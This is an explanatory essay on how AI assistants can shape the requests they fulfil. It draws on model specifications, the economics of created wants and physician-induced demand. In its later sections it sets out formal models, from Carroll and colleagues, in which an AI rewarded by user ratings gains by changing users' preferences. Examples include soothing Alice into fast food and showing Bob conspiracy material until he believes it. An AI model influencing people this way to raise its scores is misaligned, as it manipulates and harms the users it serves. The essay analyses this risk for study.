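# Request endogeneity: when an AI shapes the requests it then fulfils

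## Helping on request and the idea of welfare neutrality

Request endogeneity means that what people ask a helper for depends on what the helper has already said or done. Endogeneity is a term from economics, where a quantity is endogenous if the system under study produces it and exogenous if it comes from outside. In a model of the wheat market, for example, price is endogenous and rainfall is exogenous. Some requests to an AI assistant are endogenous, even though they seem to come from outside, because they grow out of the assistant's earlier offers, the options it chose to list and how it worded them, and the drafts and plans that people keep building on.

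Request-based helpfulness is one common account of what an AI assistant is for. On this account, an AI helps by fulfilling what people ask for, within set limits, and not by promoting what it judges to be their welfare. The request determines what counts as help, so nobody has to give the AI a theory of what is good for people. It is much less obvious that this still holds when the AI's earlier behaviour produced some of the requests.

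### Why define help by requests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions to the company's models by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products on the models, instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can displace. The model should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with something higher up. The root rules mostly forbid things, such as contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the update of 29 October 2026 with the previous version and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

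A model with a duty to help on request should do what the user asks, within its prohibitions, and need not look for other ways to improve the user's life. A duty to promote welfare is harder to limit, because someone who asks when the last train leaves might also benefit from sleeping more, changing banks and calling their sister. A model that helps on request needs only to give the train's departure time, and anyone can check whether it did.

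Another reason is respect for people's choices. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In its example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without first making the user justify the business ethically. Someone who loathes tobacco could still favour that rule, since it also protects their own requests from other people's disapproval.

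Another reason to help on request is that, as OpenAI points out, a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. A helper would need a theory of welfare and many facts about a person to judge that person's welfare, but it seems to need neither if it follows the person's request.

No large developer holds to the pure form of this standard. In the 2026 text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns equally against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and one that follows instructions only literally. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) go further from the pure standard in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They reject "naive instruction-following" and ask Claude to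 give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. The research group Forethought, in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, rejects the picture of AI as "a mere vessel for the will of the user" and argues that AI should also take the initiative to benefit society.

Request-based helpfulness is therefore an idealisation. It is still worth examining on its own, because the mixed standards rely on it whenever they leave the decision to the user. Askell and colleagues pay attention to flourishing, but they also want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

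### What "neutral" means

Welfare neutrality, the property that makes the standard attractive, bundles together claims that can fail separately.

Neutrality of aim means that the helper favours no particular view of what a good life is. It will help one person plan a silent retreat and another plan a hostile takeover. Neutrality of decision means that the helper can decide what to do without judging what is good for the person. A librarian who holds no view about how people should live, but who considers before each loan whether the book will serve the reader by the reader's own standards, has neutrality of aim without neutrality of decision. A vending machine stocked by a temperance society has only neutrality of decision, because it dispenses whatever the buyer selects without any judgement of what is good for the buyer, but its stock favours a way of life.

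The proxy claim holds that a fulfilled request is good evidence that the person benefited. This makes it natural to call fulfilling requests "help". A defender could drop the claim and say that acting on people's choices matters whether or not they benefit. That position is respectable, but it depends entirely on the choices being their own.

All of these depend on the premise, usually unstated, that the person forms the request independently of the helper. With neutrality of aim, for example, fulfilling every request favours no view of the good life only if the helper has not steered the requests towards one. If an assistant's suggestions favour getting more done, and people take them up, then faithfully fulfilling their requests moves many lives in that direction.

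Neutrality of decision is already difficult before any request exists, because a helper deciding whether to offer someone a service has no request to consult. Something else has to guide the offer, such as a guess about what is good for the person, the operator's revenue, the share of offers that users click, or a habit left over from training. OpenAI commits to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time on-site". User benefit is a better guide than revenue, but following it requires a judgement about what benefits the user, which the request was supposed to make unnecessary. A helper could avoid that judgement by making offers at random or making none, but a rule other than the user's request would still determine what the user sees.

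A request is evidence of benefit to the extent that people who would gain from a thing are more likely to ask for it than people who would not. A helper that changes who asks can make that evidence stronger or weaker.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques for making AI act as people want rest on a closely related premise, because they model a person's preferences as a single fixed scoring rule for outcomes. In their example, Alice tells her assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both requests are hers, so a rule of doing what Alice asks does not by itself determine which one to follow. They then suppose that training to maximise Alice's future satisfaction has produced an assistant that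 soothes her worries about her health, since that satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up content and eating fast food. Because the assistant has partly shaped her later request, the fact that she made it does little to settle whether the assistant should follow it.

A ban on manipulation covers only some of the ways an AI can shape users' requests. OpenAI has said its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". But an assistant that lists three ideas for dinner may have no agenda, and the user still becomes more likely to choose one of those three than a dinner it left out.

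### Endogenous and induced requests

To define the idea, take one person and two ways the helper might behave: the way it actually does, and a comparison way, called the baseline, such as making no suggestions. Each gives some probability to every request *q* the person might make. The person's requests are endogenous, relative to that baseline, if the two distributions differ:

P(*q* | actual behaviour) ≠ P(*q* | baseline) for at least one request *q*.

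An induced request is a particular request that the person would not have made under the baseline. Choosing that baseline is a formal problem in itself, and the AI's silence is not always the natural choice.

The definition doesn't require intent, or even a system that learns. When a system does learn and its behaviour changes the inputs it receives, this is called auto-induced distribution shift. Totals don't always reveal induced requests. If an assistant moves ten people from asking for tea to asking for coffee, and ten others from coffee to tea, it has induced twenty requests but the totals are unchanged.

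Helpers shape requests through at least four channels, of which suggestions are the most visible. Suppose a man asks for a packing list for Lisbon, the assistant adds that it could also plan his three days there, and he says yes. The assistant's own messages have no authority in OpenAI's ranking of instructions, but the man's "yes" gives the assistant's idea the authority of a user's instruction. By Mowshowitz's account, under the newer Spec the model should check with the user when a new opportunity comes up that the user might want. If anything, this makes such exchanges more likely.

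A framing can change what someone asks for through wording alone. A person whose spare cash is described as "money losing value to inflation" may ask how to invest it, but the same person may ask for a safe savings account if the same sum is called "a cushion for emergencies."

When a helper offers a menu of options, it influences the request through what it lists. Suppose a woman asks an assistant what she can do about a noisy neighbour. The assistant suggests a formal letter, mediation or a complaint to the council, but doesn't mention knocking on the neighbour's door, and she asks it to draft the letter.

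An assistant's past outputs shape requests more slowly. For example, an assistant might write the opening chapter of someone's novel in the present tense, and the next forty requests would then be about a present-tense novel. Someone who read only the fortieth conversation would think the assistant was serving the writer's settled taste, and would not see that the tense came from the chapter the assistant wrote.

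### What changes when a request changes

We cannot tell from a changed request alone what caused the change. Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what the AI does. This makes proofs easier, but it is too coarse for judging neutrality. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, separates effects on beliefs, values and actions, which is closer to the detail needed. But judging neutrality also requires distinguishing true beliefs from false ones, and accounting for changes in requests that have causes outside anyone's mind.

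The easiest case for neutrality is one in which the person gains knowledge. Someone learns that glare on a screen can cause headaches and asks for a blind. Their aims haven't changed, and the new request serves those aims better, which strengthens the proxy claim. This kind of influence is welcome under request-based helpfulness. It also fits OpenAI's stated aim, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), of strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It still strains neutrality of decision somewhat, because the assistant cannot mention every true and relevant fact and has to choose among them.

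False beliefs seriously weaken the proxy claim that requests are evidence of benefit, but a critic can show the problem while staying neutral about what makes a life good. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that their laptop's warranty lapses without a yearly service, and the customer asks it to book one. The request is sincere, but it is almost no evidence that the service will benefit the customer. The critic can show the mistake by appealing only to the customer's own aim of keeping the warranty, which doesn't require the service.

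That critic has a much weaker case when a person's preferences shift. The person has learned nothing new and has no false beliefs about the matter, but comes to want something else. For example, someone who never noticed furniture starts to care a good deal about having a handsome room. Fulfilling the request helps by the standard of the new want, but may waste a month's wages by the standard of the old one. Choosing between these standards takes either a rule about which version of the person counts or a view about which wants are worth having, and neutrality of aim was meant to let the helper avoid taking such a view.

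An AI can change how much effort a request takes without changing what the person believes or wants. Working out that one would like a new pension plan, and describing it, might take an hour, while accepting an offer of one takes a word. Acceptance shows only that the plan seemed worth saying yes to and worth whatever the person must give up for it later, so it is weaker evidence of a strong want than an unprompted request. The offer may also let someone act on a want they have had for years but never had a free evening to pursue. Effort also matters for neutrality of aim, because a helper that makes some kinds of life much easier to ask for than others favours them in practice.

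Finally, the mix of users can change even if no individual user does. If an assistant keeps offering home improvements, people who enjoy them may use it more, and people who want a quick answer may leave. The share of home-improvement requests then rises. The definition above compares one person's requests under two assistant behaviours, so a change of audience doesn't count as inducing requests from the people who stayed. It can still look like influence in a company's monthly figures, and a developer who trains the next model on those requests will fit it to the people who remained.

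### The desk lamp: an invented example

In an invented example, 100 people ask an assistant to find them a desk lamp. If the assistant only finds the lamp, 5 of them go on to ask for a redesign of their home office. If it offers a redesign afterwards, 30 ask for one. In both cases, the assistant competently does everything they ask.

| | Lamp requests | Redesign requests | Requests fulfilled | Fulfilment score |
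|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer (baseline) | 100 | 5 | 105 of 105 | 100% |
| Offer | 100 | 30 | 130 of 130 | 100% |

The score does not reflect the 25 requests that the offer induced, because it divides fulfilled requests by requests made, and the offer raised both by 25. A company that counted fulfilled requests instead would see a rise from 105 to 130 and might well record it as an improvement in helpfulness.

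The figure of 25 induced requests is correct only if the offer put nobody off. If 2 of the original 5 people found it pushy and dropped the idea, then 27 of the 30 requests are induced, although the net change is still 25. In either case, the assistant can't tell which of the people now asking would have asked anyway.

The score does not measure whether those people are better off. It would be the same for someone who had worked in bad light for years without realising it, someone who took the offer to mean that the lamp would not fit the room as it was, someone who had just discovered a taste for interiors, and someone who had been meaning to do this since the spring.

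More arithmetic does not solve the problem, because the table does not show how many of the people who ask would gain from a redesign. Suppose that 40 of the 100 would gain, and that 4 of the 5 who ask unprompted are among them. An unprompted request then indicates a gain 80% of the time. After the offer, 30 people ask. If 27 of them would gain, the figure rises to 90%, but if only 15 would, it falls to 50%. Both cases fit the table, and both assume that who would gain is already fixed, which is doubtful if the offer works by changing what some of these people want from a room.

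## Arguments from economics and philosophy about wants a supplier creates

Long before AI assistants existed, economists were arguing about wants that suppliers create, mostly with advertising in mind. Suppose a hat maker advertises to make people want hats, then sells them the hats. The hat maker can defend the sale by saying that the customers got what they asked for, just as a developer could defend the desk-lamp assistant's redesigns.

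### Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the view that even a rich country should put the production of more goods first because people want them. He argued that this reasoning works only if the wants exist independently of the production. "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants," he wrote.

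Galbraith objected to a loop in which satisfying wants creates more of them. He did not object to wants merely because their origins were strange. If demons attacked a man every morning and filled him with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, he would have every reason to seek out those goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons.

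Galbraith described two ways in which production creates wants: people see what their neighbours have and want it too, and producers advertise. He called this the dependence effect. His cautious conclusion was that we can no longer assume welfare is higher when production is higher, since it may be the same. He also concluded, more boldly, that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent, since a hungry man does not need to be told that he needs food. The cautious conclusion is the one that threatens the proxy claim, because if a supplier also created the want for what it sells, the sale is weak evidence that the buyer is better off.

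Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that most wants are not innate but denied that this makes them unimportant. He wrote that innate wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from the society around them. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and Hayek did not think his taste for Jane Austen mattered less because he had learned it from others. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and nobody concludes from this that literature is worthless.

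This refutes the bold conclusion, since literature has the loop Galbraith complained of and still seems worth having. It weakens the cautious one less. Only some of the wants that suppliers create are worth satisfying, and a purchase alone can't show which. In Austen's case there is plenty of other evidence, because people reread her for decades without anyone selling them anything.

Hayek also argued that no producer determines what people want, because each is one influence among many, competing with other producers who also try to influence consumers, and consumers still choose between their offers. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". But he thought that even if only one producer put pressure on a consumer, the example of other people would soon offset the harm.

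### How far the reply covers an assistant

Hayek's point about learned wants applies fully to AI assistants. An assistant that gets someone interested in birdsong may have done them a great favour. His point about competition applies less clearly, because it depends on how the market works, and a conversation with an assistant is an unusual market.

The same assistant makes the suggestion, lists the alternatives and then does the work. In Hayek's market, rival sellers compete side by side, but no rival is present in the conversation to mention an option the assistant left out. The assistant can also fit its offer to what the person typed two minutes ago, which a billboard can't do. Other people's choices are a weaker corrective if they use the same assistant. A woman who gets the idea of a kitchen island from it may find that three of her friends have asked for one after getting the same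 suggestion.

However, people bring most of their purposes to an assistant from their jobs and families, and they can ignore its suggestions or open a competitor's assistant in another tab. In the desk-lamp example, 70 of the 100 people never ask for a redesign, even after the offer. The supplier doesn't determine anyone's wants in that example, so it falls well short of the situation in Hayek's concession.

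But even a mild suggestion can weaken the proxy claim if the people it prompts to make requests are less likely to gain from them. Hayek's reply therefore answers the charge that wants created by suggestions are worthless, but it doesn't settle how well a fulfilled request indicates that the person gained.

Galbraith's producers profited from the wants they created, a motive that an assistant may lack. An assistant that earns nothing from a redesign gives less cause for suspicion. But Galbraith counted emulation between neighbours as part of the same effect, and that involves no salesman.

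### Judging by the tastes before and after

If the origin of a want doesn't settle what it is worth, we could look instead at how things turned out, but the person may judge the outcome differently by their earlier tastes than by their later ones. John Harsanyi's *Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes* (1953) addresses this problem. Economists normally rank two situations by a person's preferences, and that method fails when the preferences differ between the two situations.

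Ian Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011), considers ranking outcomes twice, once by the preferences people would have had without the advertising and once by those they have with it, in the hope that the rankings agree. He distinguishes advertising that gives true information about products from advertising that changes which features people care about. In the first case there is a plausible reason to favour the ranking with advertising, because it rests on better information, but in the second there may be no correct ranking.

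In the desk-lamp example, 25 people asked for a redesign only because of the offer. We assume that each redesign costs its buyer £200 in money and time, and we estimate what it is worth to each person by their tastes before the offer and by their tastes after it, giving them the correct facts in both cases. These invented figures divide the 25 people into three groups.

| Group | People | Worth by before-tastes | Worth by after-tastes | Net gain by before-tastes | Net gain by after-tastes |
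|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in bad light for years | 10 | £260 each | £300 each | +£60 each | +£100 each |
| Acquired a taste for interiors | 10 | £80 each | £240 each | −£120 each | +£40 each |
| Underestimated the cost | 5 | £50 each | £150 each | −£150 each | −£50 each |
| Everyone | 25 | £3,650 in total | £6,150 in total | −£1,350 in total | +£1,150 in total |

Both standards give the same result for 15 of the 25 people. Those who had worked in bad light gained, and those who misjudged the cost lost. The results differ for the 10 who acquired a taste for interiors, and that difference is enough to make the total a loss under one standard and a gain under the other.

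In general, if a thing costs *c* and is worth *b* by before-tastes and *a* by after-tastes, the verdicts agree when *c* is below or above both values and conflict when it lies between them. The average redesign here is worth £146 by before-tastes and £246 by after-tastes, so by both standards, a price of £100 would have produced a total gain and a price of £300 a total loss. Cheap suggestions, such as moving the lamp to the other side of the desk, will often pass both tests. The hard cases are expensive suggestions that change people's tastes a lot.

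Neither standard is enough alone. If the test uses people's tastes after the change, a helper that changed those tastes thoroughly enough would always pass. If it uses their tastes before the change, a good deal of education would fail, since many pupils would happily have skipped it. Requiring both to agree preserves neutrality of aim, because it relies on no outside view of the good life, but it gives up neutrality of decision, because someone has to estimate what the redesign is worth to each person under both sets of tastes.

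Avinash Dixit and Norman (1976), in *Advertising and Welfare*, which they published in a journal in 1978, found a case in which the choice of standard makes no difference. Imagine that a monopolist advertises slightly more, demand rises, and the firm raises its price by Δ*P*. It was already selling *Q*₀ units, and buyers now pay *Q*₀Δ*P* more for those. That money moves from the buyers to the firm, so it raises profit without raising total welfare. Judged by before-tastes, buyers also overpay for the additional units that the advertising sells. Judged by after-tastes, they get some extra enjoyment from them. But for a small change both amounts are tiny, because each is roughly a small change in price multiplied by a small change in quantity. By either standard, then, the change in welfare is approximately

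Δ*W* ≈ Δ*Π* − *Q*₀Δ*P*,

where Δ*Π* is the change in profit after paying for the advertising. A firm that maximises profit keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing, so that Δ*Π* is about zero. The last bit of advertising then lowers welfare. If the firm was selling 1,000 units and that bit raised the price by 10p, the loss is about £100. Dixit and Norman concluded that there is too much advertising of this kind even by the tastes it creates.

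Carl Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the result does not hold with more than one consumer. The result assumes that, before the advertising, the people who would value the goods most by their later tastes already had them. That isn't generally true, so advertising can do some good by redistributing the goods. Other economists would also count as a benefit any extra pleasure buyers get from units they would have bought anyway, such as the prestige of owning a famous brand. But this means comparing satisfaction under the old tastes with satisfaction under the new, and it isn't clear what scale would measure both.

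Dixit and Norman's result doesn't transfer easily to assistants, because it depends on the price rise, and an assistant with a flat monthly fee doesn't become more expensive when somebody accepts a suggestion. The useful part is their method. They hold one set of tastes fixed throughout a comparison, then repeat the comparison with the other set.

In work that began with *Notes on Endogenous Change of Tastes* (1971), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked when we can still speak consistently of improvement if tastes change. He called preferences adaptive if they lean towards what a person already has, so that someone who has *x* but prefers *y* still prefers *y* to *x* after getting it. If preferences are adaptive, a series of changes that are each an improvement by the person's tastes at the time cannot lead them back to where they started.

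A helper that creates wants can break that condition. Suppose a man's desk faces the wall, and an assistant's remarks about daylight make him want it by the window. Once he has moved it, the assistant's remarks about glare and distraction make him want it back by the wall. If each redesign costs £200, he has spent £400 to end up with the room he started with. He sincerely wanted each change when he asked for it, and the assistant has two more fulfilled requests on its record.

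### Whether there are settled wants to consult

All of this assumes that people have tastes before the helper acts, or at least afterwards. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that these tastes deserve so much authority, or that they exist at all.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster worried that people adjust their wants to what they can get. Like von Weizsäcker, he used the phrase "adaptive preferences", but he meant something more suspect. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying wants should count for much if people have, without noticing, stopped wanting whatever was out of reach. He did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want less. He also distinguished adaptation from learning, because a preference learned from experience should survive when the options change back, while one formed by adaptation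 tends to reverse.

With an assistant, this produces the reverse of Galbraith's problem. An assistant might write excellent complaint letters but be unable to make phone calls. Its users might once have wanted someone to wait on hold with their insurer, but after a year they no longer think to ask for that and ask for letters instead. Every request they make succeeds. The proxy claim fails here because of the requests nobody makes, which a record of fulfilled requests can't reveal. Elster's approach can preserve neutrality of aim, since it examines how a want arose and not what it is for. But a helper that applied it would lose neutrality of decision, because it would have to look into a want's history before acting on it.

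The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic raised a more basic difficulty in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, or a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants reversed themselves every time they chose the safer bet. A person with a fixed ranking of the two bets would not do this. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the form of the question affects what they construct.

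If that is right, the person in the desk-lamp example may have had no earlier taste for the redesign to satisfy or go against. "Would you like a redesign?" and "What would you pay for a redesign?" might get different answers, neither more authentic than the other. Without an earlier taste, there is no independently formed request, which welfare neutrality depends on. This is especially a problem for neutrality of decision, because the helper has to ask in some form. It also weakens the complaint that the helper has displaced what the person really wanted.

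The economist Charles Plott defended a more optimistic view, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have underlying preferences and learn what they are through practice and feedback. This fits choices that people make often, like what to have for lunch. It is less reassuring about rare choices, like how to redesign a home office once a decade. Even on the psychologists' view, conversation can hardly construct some wants, such as wanting a toothache to stop.

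In response, Robert Sugden's *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever those people turn out to want. A person with more options is better placed, even if their preferences are unstable or incoherent. Sugden has in mind someone who treats all their past and future choices as their own and gives no earlier or later self special authority. Offering a redesign to the 100 lamp buyers is then an improvement for all of them if they can easily refuse it, without any need to compare their tastes.

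This criterion preserves neutrality of aim, and also neutrality of decision, at least for offers that take nothing away. It does so by giving up the proxy claim, since it doesn't imply that fulfilling a request makes anyone's life go better. The criterion is harder to apply when an assistant chooses which options to list. The woman with the noisy neighbour was still free to knock on the door, though her assistant never mentioned it. If people have opportunities they never think of, leaving that option off the list doesn't violate the criterion. If they have only the opportunities they are aware of, the assistant has to choose which ones to bring to mind, and the criterion gives little help with that choice because nobody can list them all.

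### Doctors and the demand for their own services

Doctors are the best-studied example of suppliers who also advise people on what they need. The hypothesis of physician-induced demand is that doctors can shift what patients ask for towards the doctors' own interests, because patients know too little to decide independently. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2015) traces the idea to work by Evans in 1974. It quotes the health economist Thomas McGuire, who defines doctors as inducing demand when they influence it against their own view of the patient's best interests. An induced request can be good or bad for the person who makes it, but McGuire's definition covers only the bad kind. It can do so only because doctors are supposed to have a view about what is good for their patients.

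Many of the studies concern childbirth. Obstetricians have little control over how many women are pregnant, but they have a lot of influence over whether a birth is vaginal or by caesarean section. American doctors who charge a fee for each service typically earn a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean.

Gruber and Owings (1996), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, used the 13.5% fall in American fertility between 1970 and 1982 because it reduced obstetricians' incomes without altering any individual patient's medical needs. If obstetricians were making up for lost births by performing more caesareans, which paid better, caesareans should have increased most in states where fertility fell most. Gruber and Owings found this pattern by comparing changes within states, so permanent differences between states could not explain it. Ma, Norton and Lee (2011), in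 *Mind the information gap*, put the effect at 0.6 percentage points more caesareans for a 10% fall in fertility. The whole fall would then account for about 0.8 points. The American caesarean rate rose from roughly 5.5% to 18.5% over those years, so lost income explains only a small part of the rise.

Lower fertility might also have changed what mothers wanted, since parents who plan only one child may be keener on whatever birth they consider safest. Ma and colleagues tried to separate this from pressure on doctors' incomes, using 2.24 million births in Taiwan between 1996 and 2004. They used the fertility rate to measure women's preferences and the number of obstetricians per 100 births to measure financial pressure. For much of that period, Taiwan's national insurer paid nearly twice as much for a caesarean as for a vaginal birth, which gave obstetricians a strong financial incentive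 to perform caesareans. Yet falling fertility did not lead them to perform more caesareans on women with less medical knowledge. It may have led to more hospital stays for drugs that delay premature labour, whether or not the women were well informed, and a study of caesareans alone would have missed this. Doctors decided when those stays were appropriate because no guideline covered it.

Researchers have also studied changes in fees. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin estimated in 1999 that the caesarean rate rose by 0.7 percentage points when Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, paid $100 more for caesareans relative to vaginal births. Grant's *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* (2009) replicated the study with the same data and found that coincident trends explained much of the estimated effect. It put the effect of an extra $1,000, in current dollars,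 at about one percentage point. Johnson and Rehavi also point out that an increase in treatment when fees rise doesn't prove inducement, because models in which patients know as much as doctors predict it too.

Good advice also changes what patients ask for. When a woman agrees to a caesarean after talking to her obstetrician, her request looks the same whether she learned that her labour is going badly or deferred to someone with a reason to prefer surgery.

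Johnson and Rehavi got around this by studying patients who are doctors themselves. In their model, a caesarean is medically right for patients whose need is above some threshold *z*\*. The obstetrician earns an extra profit *π* from a caesarean and thinks there is a probability *p* that the patient is well informed. Informed patients refuse inappropriate surgery and resent the advice to have it. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends a caesarean to anyone whose need is above

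*z*\* − (1 − *p*)*π* / 2*p*.

When *π* is 1, the threshold falls by 4.5 if the patient has a 10% chance of being informed, by 0.5 if the chance is 50%, and not at all if it is 100%. If caesareans cost the obstetrician money, *π* is negative and uninformed patients get too few rather than too many.

They tested this on first births in California from 1996 to 2005, comparing 3,286 mothers who were doctors with other mothers from families in which at least one parent had a college degree. After adjusting for medical risk and background, the doctors' caesarean rate was 2.1 percentage points lower, or about 7%. The whole gap came from operations that followed an attempt at labour, so it didn't reflect a difference in who wanted a planned caesarean. Choice of hospital explained only about a fifth of the gap. In Texas the gap was 2.8 points, and doctors in specialties unrelated to childbirth had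 rates only slightly below other mothers', which counts against the idea that hospital staff were simply giving colleagues special treatment.

Johnson and Rehavi then looked at hospitals owned by a health insurer, which bears the cost of surgery and pays most of its doctors a salary. Mothers who were not doctors had caesarean rates about 5 percentage points lower there than elsewhere, while mothers who were doctors had the same rate in both settings. If the treating doctors had only passed on medical facts, hospital ownership should not have affected either group's rate, so the difference is strong evidence that money influenced what the less informed patients accepted. The mothers who were doctors and their babies also had fewer health complications, which suggests that the difference in treatment was not just a matter of taste.

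Suppliers may differ for reasons besides money. In *Understanding Variation in Cesarean Section Use*, Kissel and Roy (2025) report that caesarean rates vary up to tenfold between American hospitals, and substantially even for clinically similar patients. They follow doctors who move between hospitals to separate each doctor's habits from the hospital's influence. A doctor's habits can shape what patients agree to even when the doctor has no motive to mislead them, and an assistant's habitual suggestions can affect users in the same way.

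Medical knowledge may protect patients less outside the delivery room. In *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019) tested whether doctors who become patients get more of the care that guidelines recommend and less of the care that guidelines advise against. They used ten years of records from the US Military Health System, according to the medical journal *CMAJ*. Doctors did only slightly better than other patients, and not always. The setting may partly explain the contrast with childbirth. Military doctors earn salaries, and Johnson and Rehavi's model predicts little difference between informed and uninformed patients when extra treatment brings no extra profit. Frakes, Gruber and Jena also suggested, in a passage quoted by *The Hospitalist*, that patients may generally defer to the doctor treating them, even when they know nearly everything the doctor knows.

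## Formal models of an AI that influences what people want

An obstetrician who steers patients towards surgery may earn a larger fee. In one family of mathematical models, the AI has no such financial motive and is rewarded only for good ratings from the people it serves. Even so, it can often get better ratings by changing what people want than by giving them what they already want.

Carroll and colleagues, who posed the problem with the example of Alice and her fast food, also built a general model of it. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that makes a series of choices.

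### A decision process in which the person can change

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the world is in some state *s* at each step. The system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s*′ with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*, and the system receives a numerical reward for the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps. The system's actions cannot change how steps are scored, which suits chess, where no move changes what counts as winning.

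The dynamic-reward version adds a cognitive state, θ, which determines how the person scores each step. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probabilities *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*). Each cognitive state the person could reach has its own scoring rule, so every step has several scores. For example, someone trying to quit smoking would score an assistant that finds the nearest tobacconist differently after a relapse, and the model includes both scores regardless of which state the person is in when they ask.

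For each cognitive state, we can work out which policy would be best if the person in that state did all the scoring. If one policy is best by every state's scoring, the system should presumably follow it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

Their main example is Bob, who at first does not believe in conspiracy theories. At each step an AI can show him conspiracy material, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him a sceptic or turns him back into one. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, because the sceptic wants the AI never to show him the material, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer wants the AI always to show it, even if he becomes a sceptic again.

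Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the baseline. A policy influences a person if it gives their sequence of cognitive states a different probability distribution from the one under inaction:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences people, so a single exception among those policies means there is no incentive by this definition. The AI need not intend the influence. For example, an objective that rewarded an AI for acting at random would create an influence incentive wherever random behaviour changes people.

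Inaction is easier to define for Bob than for a real product such as a news feed, which has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

The model does not include requests. The closest thing is the score a person gives at a particular moment, so we have to treat a request as a report of that score. This works when the person's tastes or beliefs have changed, but works badly when an offer merely saves them effort. The offer then induces the request but may leave the person's cognitive state unchanged, in which case there was no influence by the model's definition.

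### How far ahead the system looks

Suppose we train Bob's AI to maximise the sum of the scores he gives, with each step scored by Bob as he is at that step. Sceptical Bob scores the first piece of conspiracy material at −100. It turns him into a believer, who scores every later piece at +100. After *H* steps the total is

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

That is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. Carroll and colleagues find that showing him the material every time is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps.

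A defender of this objective could accept the result and say that if believing Bob is really that happy, perhaps the AI should convert him. This defence assumes that Bob uses the same scale before and after, so that his scores can be added up. We could also argue that sceptical Bob should have objected more strongly, with a score low enough to outweigh all the later enthusiasm. Believing Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever.

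The scale used to score each cognitive state can change which policy is best, even when a person ranks the options the same way in every state. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person prefers the AI to do nothing in both of her cognitive states. In the first she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the second she scores them at 25 and 20. Influence puts her in the second state and keeps her there, while inaction returns her to the first. Over ten steps starting in the first state, constant inaction earns 50. Influencing her nine times and stopping for the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The best policy is therefore to influence her until the last step, although she always prefers inaction, because influence keeps her in the state where she scores both options higher.

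Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. It covers finite cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states, every action has a certain outcome, and a change from the first cognitive state to the second is permanent. Let *r*₁ be the highest average score per step that the AI can earn in an endless run once the person has changed, and let *r*₀ be the highest it can earn without ever changing them. If

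*r*₁ − *r*₀ > ε for some ε > 0,

then for every sufficiently long horizon, the objective of maximising the person's scores as they give them creates an influence incentive. The proof relies on the fact that the AI pays for the change only once, while the advantage grows with every step. If changing someone costs 1,000 points and then gains half a point per step, it pays after 2,000 steps. Bob's case is outside the theorem, since he recovers whenever the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar.

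The theorem applies to good changes as much as bad ones. A tutor that gets a bored pupil to enjoy algebra can meet the theorem's condition just as easily as a feed that gets Bob to enjoy conspiracy theories.

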